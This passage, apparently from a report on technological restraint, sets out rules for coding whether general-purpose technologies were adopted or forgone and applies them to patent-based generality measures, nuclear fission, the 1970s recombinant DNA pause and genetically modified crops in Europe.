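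### Working forward from a date

A fairer list works forward from a date, unlike lists of restraint, which work back from an outcome. Compiling it takes five steps.

| Step | Error it prevents | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a date, and judge promise only from documents written by then | Hindsight about which technologies mattered | Nearly every entry is famous today |
| Collect candidates from forecasts, patents and funding programmes of that date | Inheriting the blind spots of one kind of record | Adding another source changes the list a great deal |
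| Keep every candidate that meets the standard, including successes and failures | Selecting cases by how they ended | Almost all the entries have the same outcome |
| Write the coding rules before looking at outcomes | Adjusting the definitions to suit a favourite case | A rule has an exception that fits only one technology |
| Code each outcome and give a confidence level | Treating a disputed history as settled | Two people coding separately disagree, or the result depends on the doubtful cases |

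The standard for listing a technology has to be strict enough to exclude those supported only by enthusiasm. A historian might require that sources from the chosen date describe uses in at least three unrelated industries, and that someone had either demonstrated the technology or given a reason, accepted by other specialists, to think it would work. A lower standard would admit more technologies whose wide use came as a surprise, like the computer, but also a lot of hype. The same standard has to apply to technologies that succeeded and to those that somebody stopped.

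Each kind of source has gaps. Forecasts favour whatever is fashionable, patents omit secret work and anything inventors chose not to patent, and funding programmes omit ideas that no official wanted. A second source can help, as Goldfarb and colleagues show. They took their sample of technologies from the "hype cycle" lists that the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995, then checked which technologies had appeared on the covers of *Science* or *Nature* between 2000 and 2015. Most were already in their sample, but the covers added fracking, which AI Impacts names as something some countries may have resisted.

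The codes also need definitions. These would be consistent with the terms used so far:

- Adopted: people took the technology up, and no lasting restriction kept it out of its main uses.
- Delayed: people held it back or neglected it for a time, then took it up.
- Restricted: people use it, but rules keep it out of some important uses.
- Forgone: it worked, or informed people had good reason to think it would, and those who could have developed or used it decided not to and have kept to that decision.
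- Technically failed: it did not work, or nobody could make it work well or cheaply enough to compete.

The rules must specify the geographic scope of each decision, because one country can forgo a technology while its neighbour adopts it. Several entries on the AI Impacts list concern only "some countries". The simplest solution is to code each country separately and then the world as a whole. Each code also needs the date it was assigned, because someone may later revive a forgone technology, which would change its code to "delayed".

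The hardest distinction is between technologies that were forgone and those that failed technically. The best evidence is records from the time of the decision, such as test results, budgets and minutes, because participants who write memoirs decades later have reputations to protect. A project counts as a technical failure if it was already missing its own targets, and as forgone if it was meeting them and officials stopped it for another reason. Often a project was missing its targets and officials also had another reason to stop it, in which case the coder should record both reasons and lower the confidence level. When a technology was dropped as too expensive, the coder should also record why it was expensive, since public opposition and regulation can raise costs.

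### Measuring generality early

Judging promise from old documents leaves much to the historian's discretion. Economists have tried to find numerical signs of generality instead, mostly in patents. A new patent cites earlier ones, so the patents that later cite an invention give some idea of where people used it. The usual measure for a patent i is

G = 1 − Σ s²

where s is the share of the later citations to patent i that come from one technological class, and the sum runs over all the classes. If every citation comes from the same class, G is 0. If the citations come equally from five classes, each share is 0.2 and G is 1 − 5 × 0.04, or 0.8.

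*Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) used this and several other measures to search for general-purpose technologies among highly cited patents. The twenty patents that stood out were mostly in information and communications technology, notably those behind internet transactions and object-oriented software. This was encouraging, but the measures often gave conflicting results, and there was no obvious way to combine them.

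A harder test is whether such measures identify a technology that is widely accepted as general-purpose. In 2004, Moser and Nicholas tried this with electricity, examining how patents from 1976 to 2002 cited 1920s patents that belonged to publicly traded companies. Electrical patents had lower generality scores than other patents, received fewer citations on average, and saw their citations decline sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that the results contradicted the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

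Bekar and colleagues raise five objections:

1. The scores describe the few electrical patents in the sample. They do not describe electricity, which nearly every activity in a developed economy used between 1976 and 2002.
2. Some of the chemical patents that scored well depended on electricity. One was for an electrical contact, and what distinguished it was a discovery about silver-copper alloys.
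3. Inventors of televisions or computers do not usually cite electricity as a condition of their inventions, and the more familiar a technology becomes, the less people cite it.
4. Many of the changes that electricity made possible, such as the new layout of factories, were largely unpatented.
5. The study covers a small part of electricity's history and only four broad industrial categories. It leaves out computers and communications for lack of data.

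They conclude that patents can give a minimum estimate of a technology's influence but cannot rule out that it is general-purpose. These objections seem to refute the conclusion about electricity and also make the method much less useful for finding candidates, because a test that electricity fails could easily reject a similarly promising technology that was lost.

Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, similarly argues that if electricity and information technology both fail the citation tests, then either no technology meets the criteria or the measures are wrong. He replaces citations with measures drawn from the patents of the period, including how fast electrical patenting grew and how widely it combined with other technologies. Electricity passes these tests, and electrical and electronic inventions rose from about 1 per cent of American patents in 1850 to almost 10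 per cent in 1930.

This is closer to what an observer could have known at the time, but the early signal was weak. The electrical share was only 3.3 per cent in 1880, and fell from 6.5 per cent in 1890 to 5.3 per cent in 1900, when mechanical inventions still made up 38 per cent. The data also contain some hindsight, because the patent office reclassifies old patents whenever it changes its categories. A count for 1880 therefore uses classes that examiners may have drawn up much later.

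### Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, applied patent measures to a newer technology, recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. They compared the Cohen–Boyer patents on this method with a control group of patents of similar origin, testing how well the technology complemented others, how widely people could apply it and how sharply it broke with earlier work. They concluded that patent data may reveal the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The control group is an improvement, since without one it is hard to know whether a high score is unusual. But Feldman and Yoon chose recombinant DNA because it was already a credible candidate, and they had decades of citations to use.

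Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, studied nanotechnology while it was still new. Depending on which of three definitions they used, between about 4,200 and 10,100 American patents from 1975 to 2006 counted as nanotechnology patents. Nanotechnology scored higher on generality than information technology.

Their other measure gave a different result. For each of 424 patent classes, they calculated the share of new patents citing at least one nanotechnology patent. Even in the classes near the top of the ranking, the figure had reached only 7 to 9 per cent. The equivalent figures were 20 to 25 per cent for the combustion engine, included as an example of a technology tied mainly to one industry, and at least 50 per cent for information technology. At the current rate, nanotechnology would have needed more than half a century to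 catch up with information technology.

The two results are compatible because the generality score ignores how many citations a patent receives. Five citations from five classes give the same 0.8 as five hundred spread evenly over the same classes, so a new technology with a few scattered uses can look very general. The score is also least reliable for the newest technologies. Graham and Iacopetta found that it dropped for patents issued after 1995, probably because later inventors had not yet had enough time to cite them.

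### Job advertisements and the newest forecasts

Goldfarb and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in hiring. They took 21 technologies from the Gartner lists that matched skills named in 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. For each technology, they measured how evenly the jobs were spread across industries, how many and what fraction were research jobs, and how evenly the research jobs were spread. They used the spread of jobs as a proxy for pervasiveness, research jobs for continuing improvement, and the spread of research jobs for invention by the technology's users.

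By 2019 machine learning was at or near the top on all four measures. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications did well on some. Nanotechnology, 3D printing, blockchain and the internet of things looked unlikely to be general-purpose in their current form. The measures also helped predict patenting in each technology five years ahead, even after accounting for its earlier patenting.

The ranking of machine learning has held up well. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), published seven years after the last of those advertisements, says AI now meets all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria. But the same method would have missed machine learning in 2010, when only telecommunications stood out. Machine learning was not yet in wide use, and its commercial potential became clear only after an image-recognition competition in 2012. If governments had stopped machine learning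 in 2010, these measures would have given no reason to think anything important had been lost.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no ground truth", meaning no agreed list of general-purpose technologies at a comparable stage to check the scores against. They can rank technologies but cannot say how high one must score to count as general-purpose. They also warn that quantum computing may have scored poorly only because it was at an early stage.

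More data and better software have not removed these difficulties. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) studied 201,710 new technologies in American patents from 2002 to 2022. They counted a technology as new when two patent codes appeared together for the first time. They used a program to sort the technologies by how later inventors reused each combination over the years, then tried to predict the result from seven facts available in the first year.

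Yousef and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the seven facts together scored 0.914, but predictions from only the calendar year in which the technology appeared scored 0.874. Most of the apparent foresight therefore came from the year, which does not help much in choosing between candidates of the same date. When they grouped the technologies by first-year features alone, the groups barely matched the later patterns of reuse. Reuse also differs from generality, since later inventors can reuse a combination many times within one industry.

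*Cosmos 1.0* (2025), a map of emerging technologies, scores generality more simply, by how often a technology comes up across Wikipedia articles. It lists its limits as uneven coverage, delay and a focus on popularity over impact. This measure would be particularly bad for finding lost candidates, because few articles mention a technology that was stopped early, so stopping it would itself lower its score.

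Hiring and patenting data have a milder form of the same fault. A ban, or the fear of one, discourages firms from advertising jobs and inventors from filing patents. All these measures detect generality only once people have begun to realise it, so they miss potential that people were not free to act on. A high score before a halt is therefore useful evidence that a technology was promising, but a low score is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

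None of these studies shows how often a high early score turns out to be wrong. Finding this out would require scoring a full list of candidates at an early date and following all of them. Even a good measure would produce many false positives, because general-purpose technologies are rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 candidates could become general-purpose, and that a measure selects 8 of them along with 10 per cent of the other 190. It would select 27 candidates, and only about 30 per cent of those could become general-purpose.

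Keeping both successes and failures on the list makes it possible to estimate that percentage roughly. If a historian finds that three in ten of the candidates that looked as promising as a stopped technology at the same date, and that nobody stopped, became general-purpose, then 30 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate for the stopped one. It may need adjusting, because people do not stop technologies at random. Officials may cancel the weakest projects because those are the easiest to cancel, in which case 30 per cent is too high. They may also stop the most powerful ones out of fear, which would make it too low.

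## Judge a hard candidate: nuclear fission

Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium, releasing neutrons and heat. A reactor releases the heat slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once. Nuclear power was the one obvious candidate among the three cases that AI Impacts investigated, and both sides of the argument about AI cite it. It is hard to judge because people adopted it, but on a much smaller scale than expected, and researchers still disagree about why.

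### What people expected

In the American government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth saw no immediate prospect of nuclear cars, but thought reactors might supply power for special purposes within ten years. In 1950 the economists Sam Schurr and Jacob Marschak published *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power*, which examined possible users industry by industry, including aluminium, cement, glass, steel, railways and house heating. They expected only modest gains for the economy as a whole.

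Officials soon became more hopeful. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower proposed using atomic energy in agriculture and medicine, and to supply electricity to parts of the world that lacked it. Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission made the best-known forecast in 1954, when he said the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter" (quoted by DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute). In 1962 the commission told President Kennedy that reactors could supply half of the country's electricity by the end of the century. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that after the oil crisis of 1973, the Nixon administration wanted 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000.

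Fission easily passes a strict standard for listing candidates, such as one requiring a working demonstration and expected uses in three unrelated industries. By 1960 engineers were planning or building reactors for power stations, ships, aircraft, rockets, industrial heat and the desalination of seawater, and the commission wanted to dig harbours with nuclear explosives. Reactors were already powering submarines and supplying electricity grids in three countries. The file should also include Schurr and Marschak's doubts, which show that informed people disagreed about how much fission would matter.

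### What became of each use

| Use | What people tried | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hundreds of reactors from 1954 onwards | Still in use in over 30 countries | Adopted, though some countries gave it up |
| Submarines and warships | USS *Nautilus* put to sea in 1955 | Six navies now run nuclear submarines | Adopted |
| Merchant ships | American, German and Japanese trial ships | They cost more to run than oil-fired ships; Russia kept its nuclear icebreakers | Technically failed, on cost |
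| Aircraft | Ground tests of reactor-heated jet engines | The United States cancelled the work in 1961 | Technically failed, with safety a second reason |
| Rockets | Ground tests of complete engines in Nevada | The United States cancelled the work in 1973 | Forgone, for want of a mission |
| Industrial heat and desalination | A few plants, such as one at Aktau in Kazakhstan | Fossil fuels were usually cheaper | Adopted in a few places |
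| Excavation | 27 American tests and over 100 Soviet explosions for civilian purposes | The programmes ended in 1977 and 1988 | Forgone, with medium confidence |

The aircraft programme ran for about fifteen years and cost about a billion dollars. A modified bomber carried a small working reactor on test flights, but the reactor did not power the plane. The shielding needed to protect a crew made an aircraft very heavy, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. When Kennedy cancelled the programme, he said that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. Long-range missiles were also taking over the aircraft's intended role. Maas is right that worries about risk contributed, but the project was missing its own targets, so technical failure is the better code for this case.

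The rockets worked, at least on the ground. They got roughly twice as much push from each kilogram of propellant as the best chemical rockets, and their obvious use was a crewed flight to Mars. The Nixon administration had no plans for one and stopped the programme. This technically meets the definition of a forgone technology, since it worked and the people who could have used it decided against it. But the only likely customer had lost interest, so the decision took no restraint. Any case coded as "forgone" therefore needs a recorded reason, to distinguish restraint from indifference.

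Excavation with nuclear explosives comes closest to being a use of fission that the whole world has given up. The US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Its largest crater, in Nevada, was nearly 400 metres wide and about 100 metres deep. In 1962 the commission shelved a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska, after objections from Inupiat residents and from biologists who had studied the site. The 1963 test ban treaty then prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it, which made it very difficult to dig large canals this way. Three tests between 1967 and 1973 released natural gas from rock, but the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require a referendum before any further nuclear explosion there.

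AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of restraint that it has not investigated. The treaty, the protests and the vote support that reading, but the unsaleable gas does not, nor does the fact that ordinary explosives and bulldozers could dig most of the same holes. Plowshare had too narrow a range of uses to be a forgone general-purpose technology, even if we confidently coded it as "forgone". The case for fission as a whole depends mostly on electricity.

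### Why electricity fell short

American reactors became much slower and more expensive to build. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, construction took 40 to 60 months for plants completed in the 1960s and routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Over roughly the same period, the "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, rose from about $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity.

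Economists usually describe such trends with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the total built so far, the learning rate is

LR = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115 per cent for 107 American plants, meaning that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15. Published projections had assumed falls of between 1 and 10 per cent. Because an average over many designs could hide savings within each one, they also looked separately at the four standard designs that utilities had built in quantity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

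Other countries did better, though it is not clear how much better. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. A summary with the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three researchers worked, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in several countries and fell steadily in South Korea, so Lovering and colleagues concluded that fission has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

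Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected this, objecting that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay, one of the main things that went wrong. By their estimate, the French figures leave out €33 billion of a true total of €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. In their reading of the same data, costs rose from the 1970s onwards almost everywhere else.

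China has since become the more important exception. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Liu and colleagues credit domestic supply chains, stable regulation, cheap state finance and good management.

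Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data from China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. Construction times are easier to check from outside, and Liu and colleagues report that Chinese builders typically need five or six years for a reactor, while French and American builders need roughly twice as long. Koomey and colleagues object to overnight costs mainly because they leave out interest during construction. Since faster construction reduces interest, including it would, if anything, increase China's advantage. The evidence favours the view that costs need not rise, but the countries that held them down did so with heavy state support.

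The coding depends heavily on how much of the American increase came from regulation. *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, attributes half of construction delays, or 15 months on average, to redesign and rework that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed. But it calls these costly changes the inevitable result of how the industry chose to commercialise reactors, and does not blame inefficient regulation.

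Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision made up 72 per cent of the increase in cost for one standard design between 1976 and 1987. They also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of its rise in cost between 1976 and 2017 to interference from safety inspections and procedures, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials or getting in one another's way.

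That 30 per cent is probably a low estimate of the effect of regulation, because some of the redesign was also meant to improve safety. It also comes from a structure whose direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. Nordhaus, one of Lovering's co-authors, dismisses the common alternative explanation, that costs rose because companies kept changing their designs, as a way of denying that regulation had any significant effect. But regulation cannot be the whole explanation. The Breakthrough Institute points out that builders finished St. Lucie 2 in Florida in six years for $3,100 a kilowatt, under the same national regulator and in the same period as some of the worst overruns.

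Some of the regulation may also have made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle (2022)* finds that a 1 per cent longer review of an American reactor's operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reportable safety events later. This is a correlation, but it held when the study controlled for many other factors. If a reactor has to be safe to count as a workable technology, some of what looks like political restraint was part of making reactors work.

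### Opposition and accidents

Local politics also seems to have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants (2020)* finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Expensive labour or land is a less likely explanation, because either would probably have raised the cost of coal plants too.

The effect of accidents is more disputed. Poberejsky and Gex studied the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Using synthetic control, they compared the United States with a weighted mixture of other countries and estimated that the US could have 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) put the turning point at the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Afterwards, the yearly growth in operating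 reactors fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country in democracies, and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. They also found that donations from fossil-fuel companies to members of Congress became associated with anti-nuclear votes only after Chernobyl.

Makarin and colleagues point out that the American fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island. But they count operating reactors, which reflect decisions made many years earlier. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s were already under construction when the accident happened. According to the Breakthrough Institute, no American plant began construction between the accident and 2009. Votes in Congress after 1986 cannot have caused a halt that had begun by 1979, though the fossil-fuel lobby may have prolonged it.

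The decline had started before Three Mile Island. DIW Berlin dates the fall in new building worldwide to 1975, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that, before the accident, utilities cancelled only three reactors that were already under construction, compared with 32 between 1980 and 1984. Both sets of figures can be right if utilities first cancelled reactors they had not started building and then abandoned half-built ones. The estimate of 200 lost reactors is harder to accept, because the method attributes to the accident anything else that reduced reactor building more in the United States than in the comparison countries after 1979. Poberejsky and Gex themselves describe slow growth in demand and serious cost overruns in the years before the accident.

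### The position in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear power supplied 8.4 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, down from 8.7 per cent in 2024, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures reported in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026). The agency counted 413 reactors with a combined capacity of 377 gigawatts. Its director general gave the share as 10 per cent in October 2026 (*Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, ABC News, 2026), but this looks like a rounder version of the same figure. *Global highlights for 2025* (World Nuclear Association) puts the share at about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. Reactors now produce more electricity than ever, but total demand has grown faster.

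New construction is concentrated in a few countries. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) records 3 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025 and 3 gigawatts of retirements. Construction began on ten reactors that year, nine in China and one in Russia. Reactors under construction in 15 countries have a combined capacity of 78 gigawatts, close to the highest level in thirty years, and half of that capacity is in China. The IAEA expects world capacity to reach between 696 and 1,284 gigawatts by 2060.

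### Two ways to code the case

If we count generously, fission is a candidate that people partly gave up through political choice. They had expected it to power transport and industry as well as the grid, but it ended up supplying less than a tenth of the world's electricity. Germany is the best example. In 2009 its government was reconsidering an earlier plan to close its reactors. According to Poberejsky and Gex, the government cancelled the extension of the reactors' licences three days after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and within three months it had committed to closing them all by 2022. Germany has since shut every one. These were working plants in a rich industrial country, so the technology had not failed there. AI Impacts dates the restraint in Italy to a 1987 referendum and the American case to 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California.

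On a strict coding, fission does not count as a forgone general-purpose technology. It is mainly an expensive way to generate electricity. Dozens of countries still use it, and several are expanding it. People dropped most of its other uses because cheaper alternatives worked. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power applied only to Germany, and German industry could still buy electricity from other sources.

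The two codings differ mainly on three matters of fact.

| Question | Evidence for the generous coding | Evidence for the strict coding |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone decide to stop for good? | Germany has closed all its reactors | 413 reactors operate, and Japan is restarting those it suspended after Fukushima |
| Did politics make it expensive? | Delays imposed by regulators; higher costs in states with pro-environmental politics | Poor site management; new building falling before the accidents |
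| Would cheap reactors have found uses across the economy? | Official hopes of the 1950s and 1960s | Trials of aircraft and merchant ships ended mainly for technical or economic reasons |

The first question is enough to code the world as a whole as "adopted", because a technology with 78 gigawatts under construction could hardly count as forgone. At the national level, Germany is "forgone" so far, Japan is "delayed", and the United States is somewhere between "delayed" and "restricted". So fission shows that a rich country can give up a working energy technology, at least while its neighbours keep theirs, but it does not refute the strong wording of the claim, that nobody can forgo a candidate.

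The second question affects how much of the shortfall to count as restraint. By Pielke's figures, the cost of an American plant rose from $1,000 a kilowatt to $11,000. If regulation caused 30 per cent of that rise, a late plant would still have cost $8,000 a kilowatt without it, eight times as much as an early one. If regulation and opposition together caused 70 per cent, a late plant would have cost $4,000 without them, and many of the plants that utilities cancelled might have gone ahead. Nobody has measured this share well for a whole plant.

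France is the best evidence on the third question, because its government pushed nuclear power harder than almost any other. Reactors supply about two-thirds of French electricity and drive some of the navy's ships, but they did not spread to cars, merchant ships or aircraft. France used fission to supply electricity, which was already a general-purpose technology, and French factories do not invent different products because their electricity is nuclear. This suggests that with less political resistance, fission would have become a much bigger energy source but perhaps still not a general-purpose technology.

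### The substitutes defence

Barnett and colleagues argue that a technology is easy to constrain when "readily available substitutes" do about the same job for nearly the same price. They put nuclear power in this category because people without reactors can still heat their homes and run their devices on coal, oil, gas or hydropower. They say the "true test" is a technology with unique capabilities, such as nuclear weapons. These were far more powerful than any alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

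This rests on a sound economic idea, that giving up a technology costs only the difference between it and the next best alternative. If nuclear electricity costs 8 cents a unit and coal 9, a country that refuses reactors loses 1 cent on each unit, however useful electricity is. The history of fission supports the argument. Nuclear submarines can stay underwater for months, which no diesel submarine can do, and navies paid for them despite the expense and danger. Nuclear cargo ships do the same work as oil-fired ones, and the trial ships had few successors. The reactors were similar, so the different outcomes probably reflect what the alternatives could do.

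A condition like this is a principled limit if people can apply it before they know the outcome and do apply it to successes as well as failures. Barnett and colleagues' version meets the first requirement reasonably well, since anyone in 1955 could have seen that coal would compete with uranium. The second is harder to meet, because early steam engines competed with horses and water wheels, and early electric lamps competed with gas. A defender who excludes fission because it had substitutes but still counts early steam is using the condition to remove a counterexample. Applied consistently, the condition also excludes the early decades of steam and electricity, which leaves a much shorter historical record to support the claim.

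The condition also changes the claim from "humanity has never forgone a general-purpose technology" to "humanity has never forgone a technology with large advantages that nothing else can provide". The new claim is close to the moderate wording and is a more plausible statement about human behaviour, but it applies to AI only if AI has such advantages over the alternatives. The relevant alternative to a more capable system may be a slightly less capable one already in use.

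Nuclear weapons are a mixed test even of the revised claim. They support it in one respect, because nobody managed to keep the major powers from getting them. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

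The weapons then spread much less than people had expected. In 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Sweden gave up its programme even though it had the skills and had done much of the research. If states always pursued irreplaceable military advantages, there should be more than nine nuclear states.

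A defender can answer that countries such as Japan and Germany had a substitute in the protection of American weapons. That is probably true, and it helps explain their choice. But if an alliance can count as a substitute for a bomb, it is hard to think of a forgone technology for which nobody could name a substitute afterwards, and the condition no longer rules anything out in advance. To keep it testable, its supporters would have to say, before looking at a case, how good a substitute must be.

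Hatz also reports a common objection to the whole comparison, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI is a general-purpose one. This counts against using the weapons to support a claim about general-purpose technologies. They are better evidence about how states behave when they fear a rival will get ahead.

### Whether the restraint or the lack of unique uses came first

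The substitutes defence assumes that people restrained fission because it had no irreplaceable uses. But it could lack those uses because people restrained it. Electricity became irreplaceable only gradually, and perhaps fission would have too if regulation and public fear had not made it expensive and discouraged experiments. Poberejsky and Gex find some support for this in patents. They estimate that the branch of nuclear physics concerned with getting energy from radioactive sources has lost about $3 billion worth of patents since Three Mile Island.

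The order of events mostly supports the defence. Governments spent freely on nuclear aircraft, rockets and ships in the 1950s and 1960s, before there was a mass movement against nuclear power. The aircraft programme ended in 1961. A plan to build a combined power and desalination plant off the coast of California collapsed in 1968 after its estimated cost rose steeply. People had therefore tried most direct uses of fission, and been disappointed, before public opposition could have stopped them. The exception is excavation, which protest and a treaty restricted from the early 1960s.

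It is less clear what very cheap nuclear electricity would have led to. Cheaper power might have made it worthwhile to desalinate seawater on a large scale or to make fuel from hydrogen, and some of those industries might have come to depend on reactors. No country has had reactors cheap enough to find out. China may come closest, since its costs have stayed level and it is building half the world's new capacity, but reactors still supply only about 5 per cent of its electricity. In 2024 the Tianwan nuclear plant in eastern China began piping steam to a nearby petrochemical complex. This is one of the industrial uses people hoped for in the 1950s, and it replaces steam the complex could have made by burning coal.

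## Judge candidates in biotechnology, nanotechnology and computer networks

Fission spread widely but fell short of expectations. Three other candidates had different outcomes. Scientists paused some biotechnology research and then resumed it. Nobody has built the machines proposed by advocates of molecular nanotechnology, and the Soviet leadership refused to fund a national computer network called OGAS. The codes used for fission (adopted, delayed, restricted, forgone and technically failed) also apply to these cases, though not always exactly.

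### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different organisms, for example to make bacteria produce human insulin. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was combining DNA from a tumour virus with other DNA. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that tumour genes might get into E. coli, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg paused the work because he could not be sure it was safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

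Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was conditional, to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The eleven signatories, who included pioneers of the method, admitted that the risk was only potential and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

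Some scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume the research. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The method had no practical use yet, but they expected important ones and warned of problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. Recombinant DNA was therefore a candidate by 1975 even on a strict standard, since it worked in the laboratory and specialists foresaw uses in three unrelated sectors.

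In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At first the rules bound only NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

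Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain of E. coli was to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules, so they barely changed for two and a half years. Looser rules took effect in January 1979. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes further relaxation in 1980 and an exemption in July 1981 for research with the usual E. coli strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used.

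The outcome was less certain at the time than it looks now. Fredrickson recalls that the voluntary agreements were losing influence over scientists by 1976, that members of one Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and that Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research. According to Johnson, one proposal in Congress was a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. None of the bills became law. An American ban would probably have delayed the field without ending it, because Britain was writing its own, more flexible rules.

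Recombinant DNA is best coded as "adopted", and the experiments that scientists put off as "delayed". The case shows that researchers can pause work on a promising candidate, but these researchers never set out to forgo it.

### Crops, embryos and clones

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that are soon lifted, as with recombinant DNA, from those that governments turn into indefinite bans, as with human cloning and heritable genome editing. Genetically modified crops in Europe fit neither description well.

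The European Union has approved only one such crop for cultivation, an insect-resistant maize called MON810 (Guerrero, 2025, *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025*). Spanish farmers have grown insect-resistant maize since 1998. In 2024 MON810 covered about 70,000 hectares in the EU, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal, according to the French food safety agency ANSES. Farmers worldwide grew about 216 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2025, according to the Japanese agriculture ministry (MAFF, *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*). The EU's 2024 area equals about 0.03 per cent of that total.

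Much of this restraint comes from national governments. Nineteen member states asked to keep MON810 out of all or part of their territory, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016) records. Under the rules in the European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*, a government can cite land use, farming policy or social and economic effects, and does not have to show that a crop is dangerous. Europeans still import these crops. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) approved or renewed four for food and animal feed, but not for planting. The code for the EU is "restricted", although a country that bans planting has so far forgone growing the crops.

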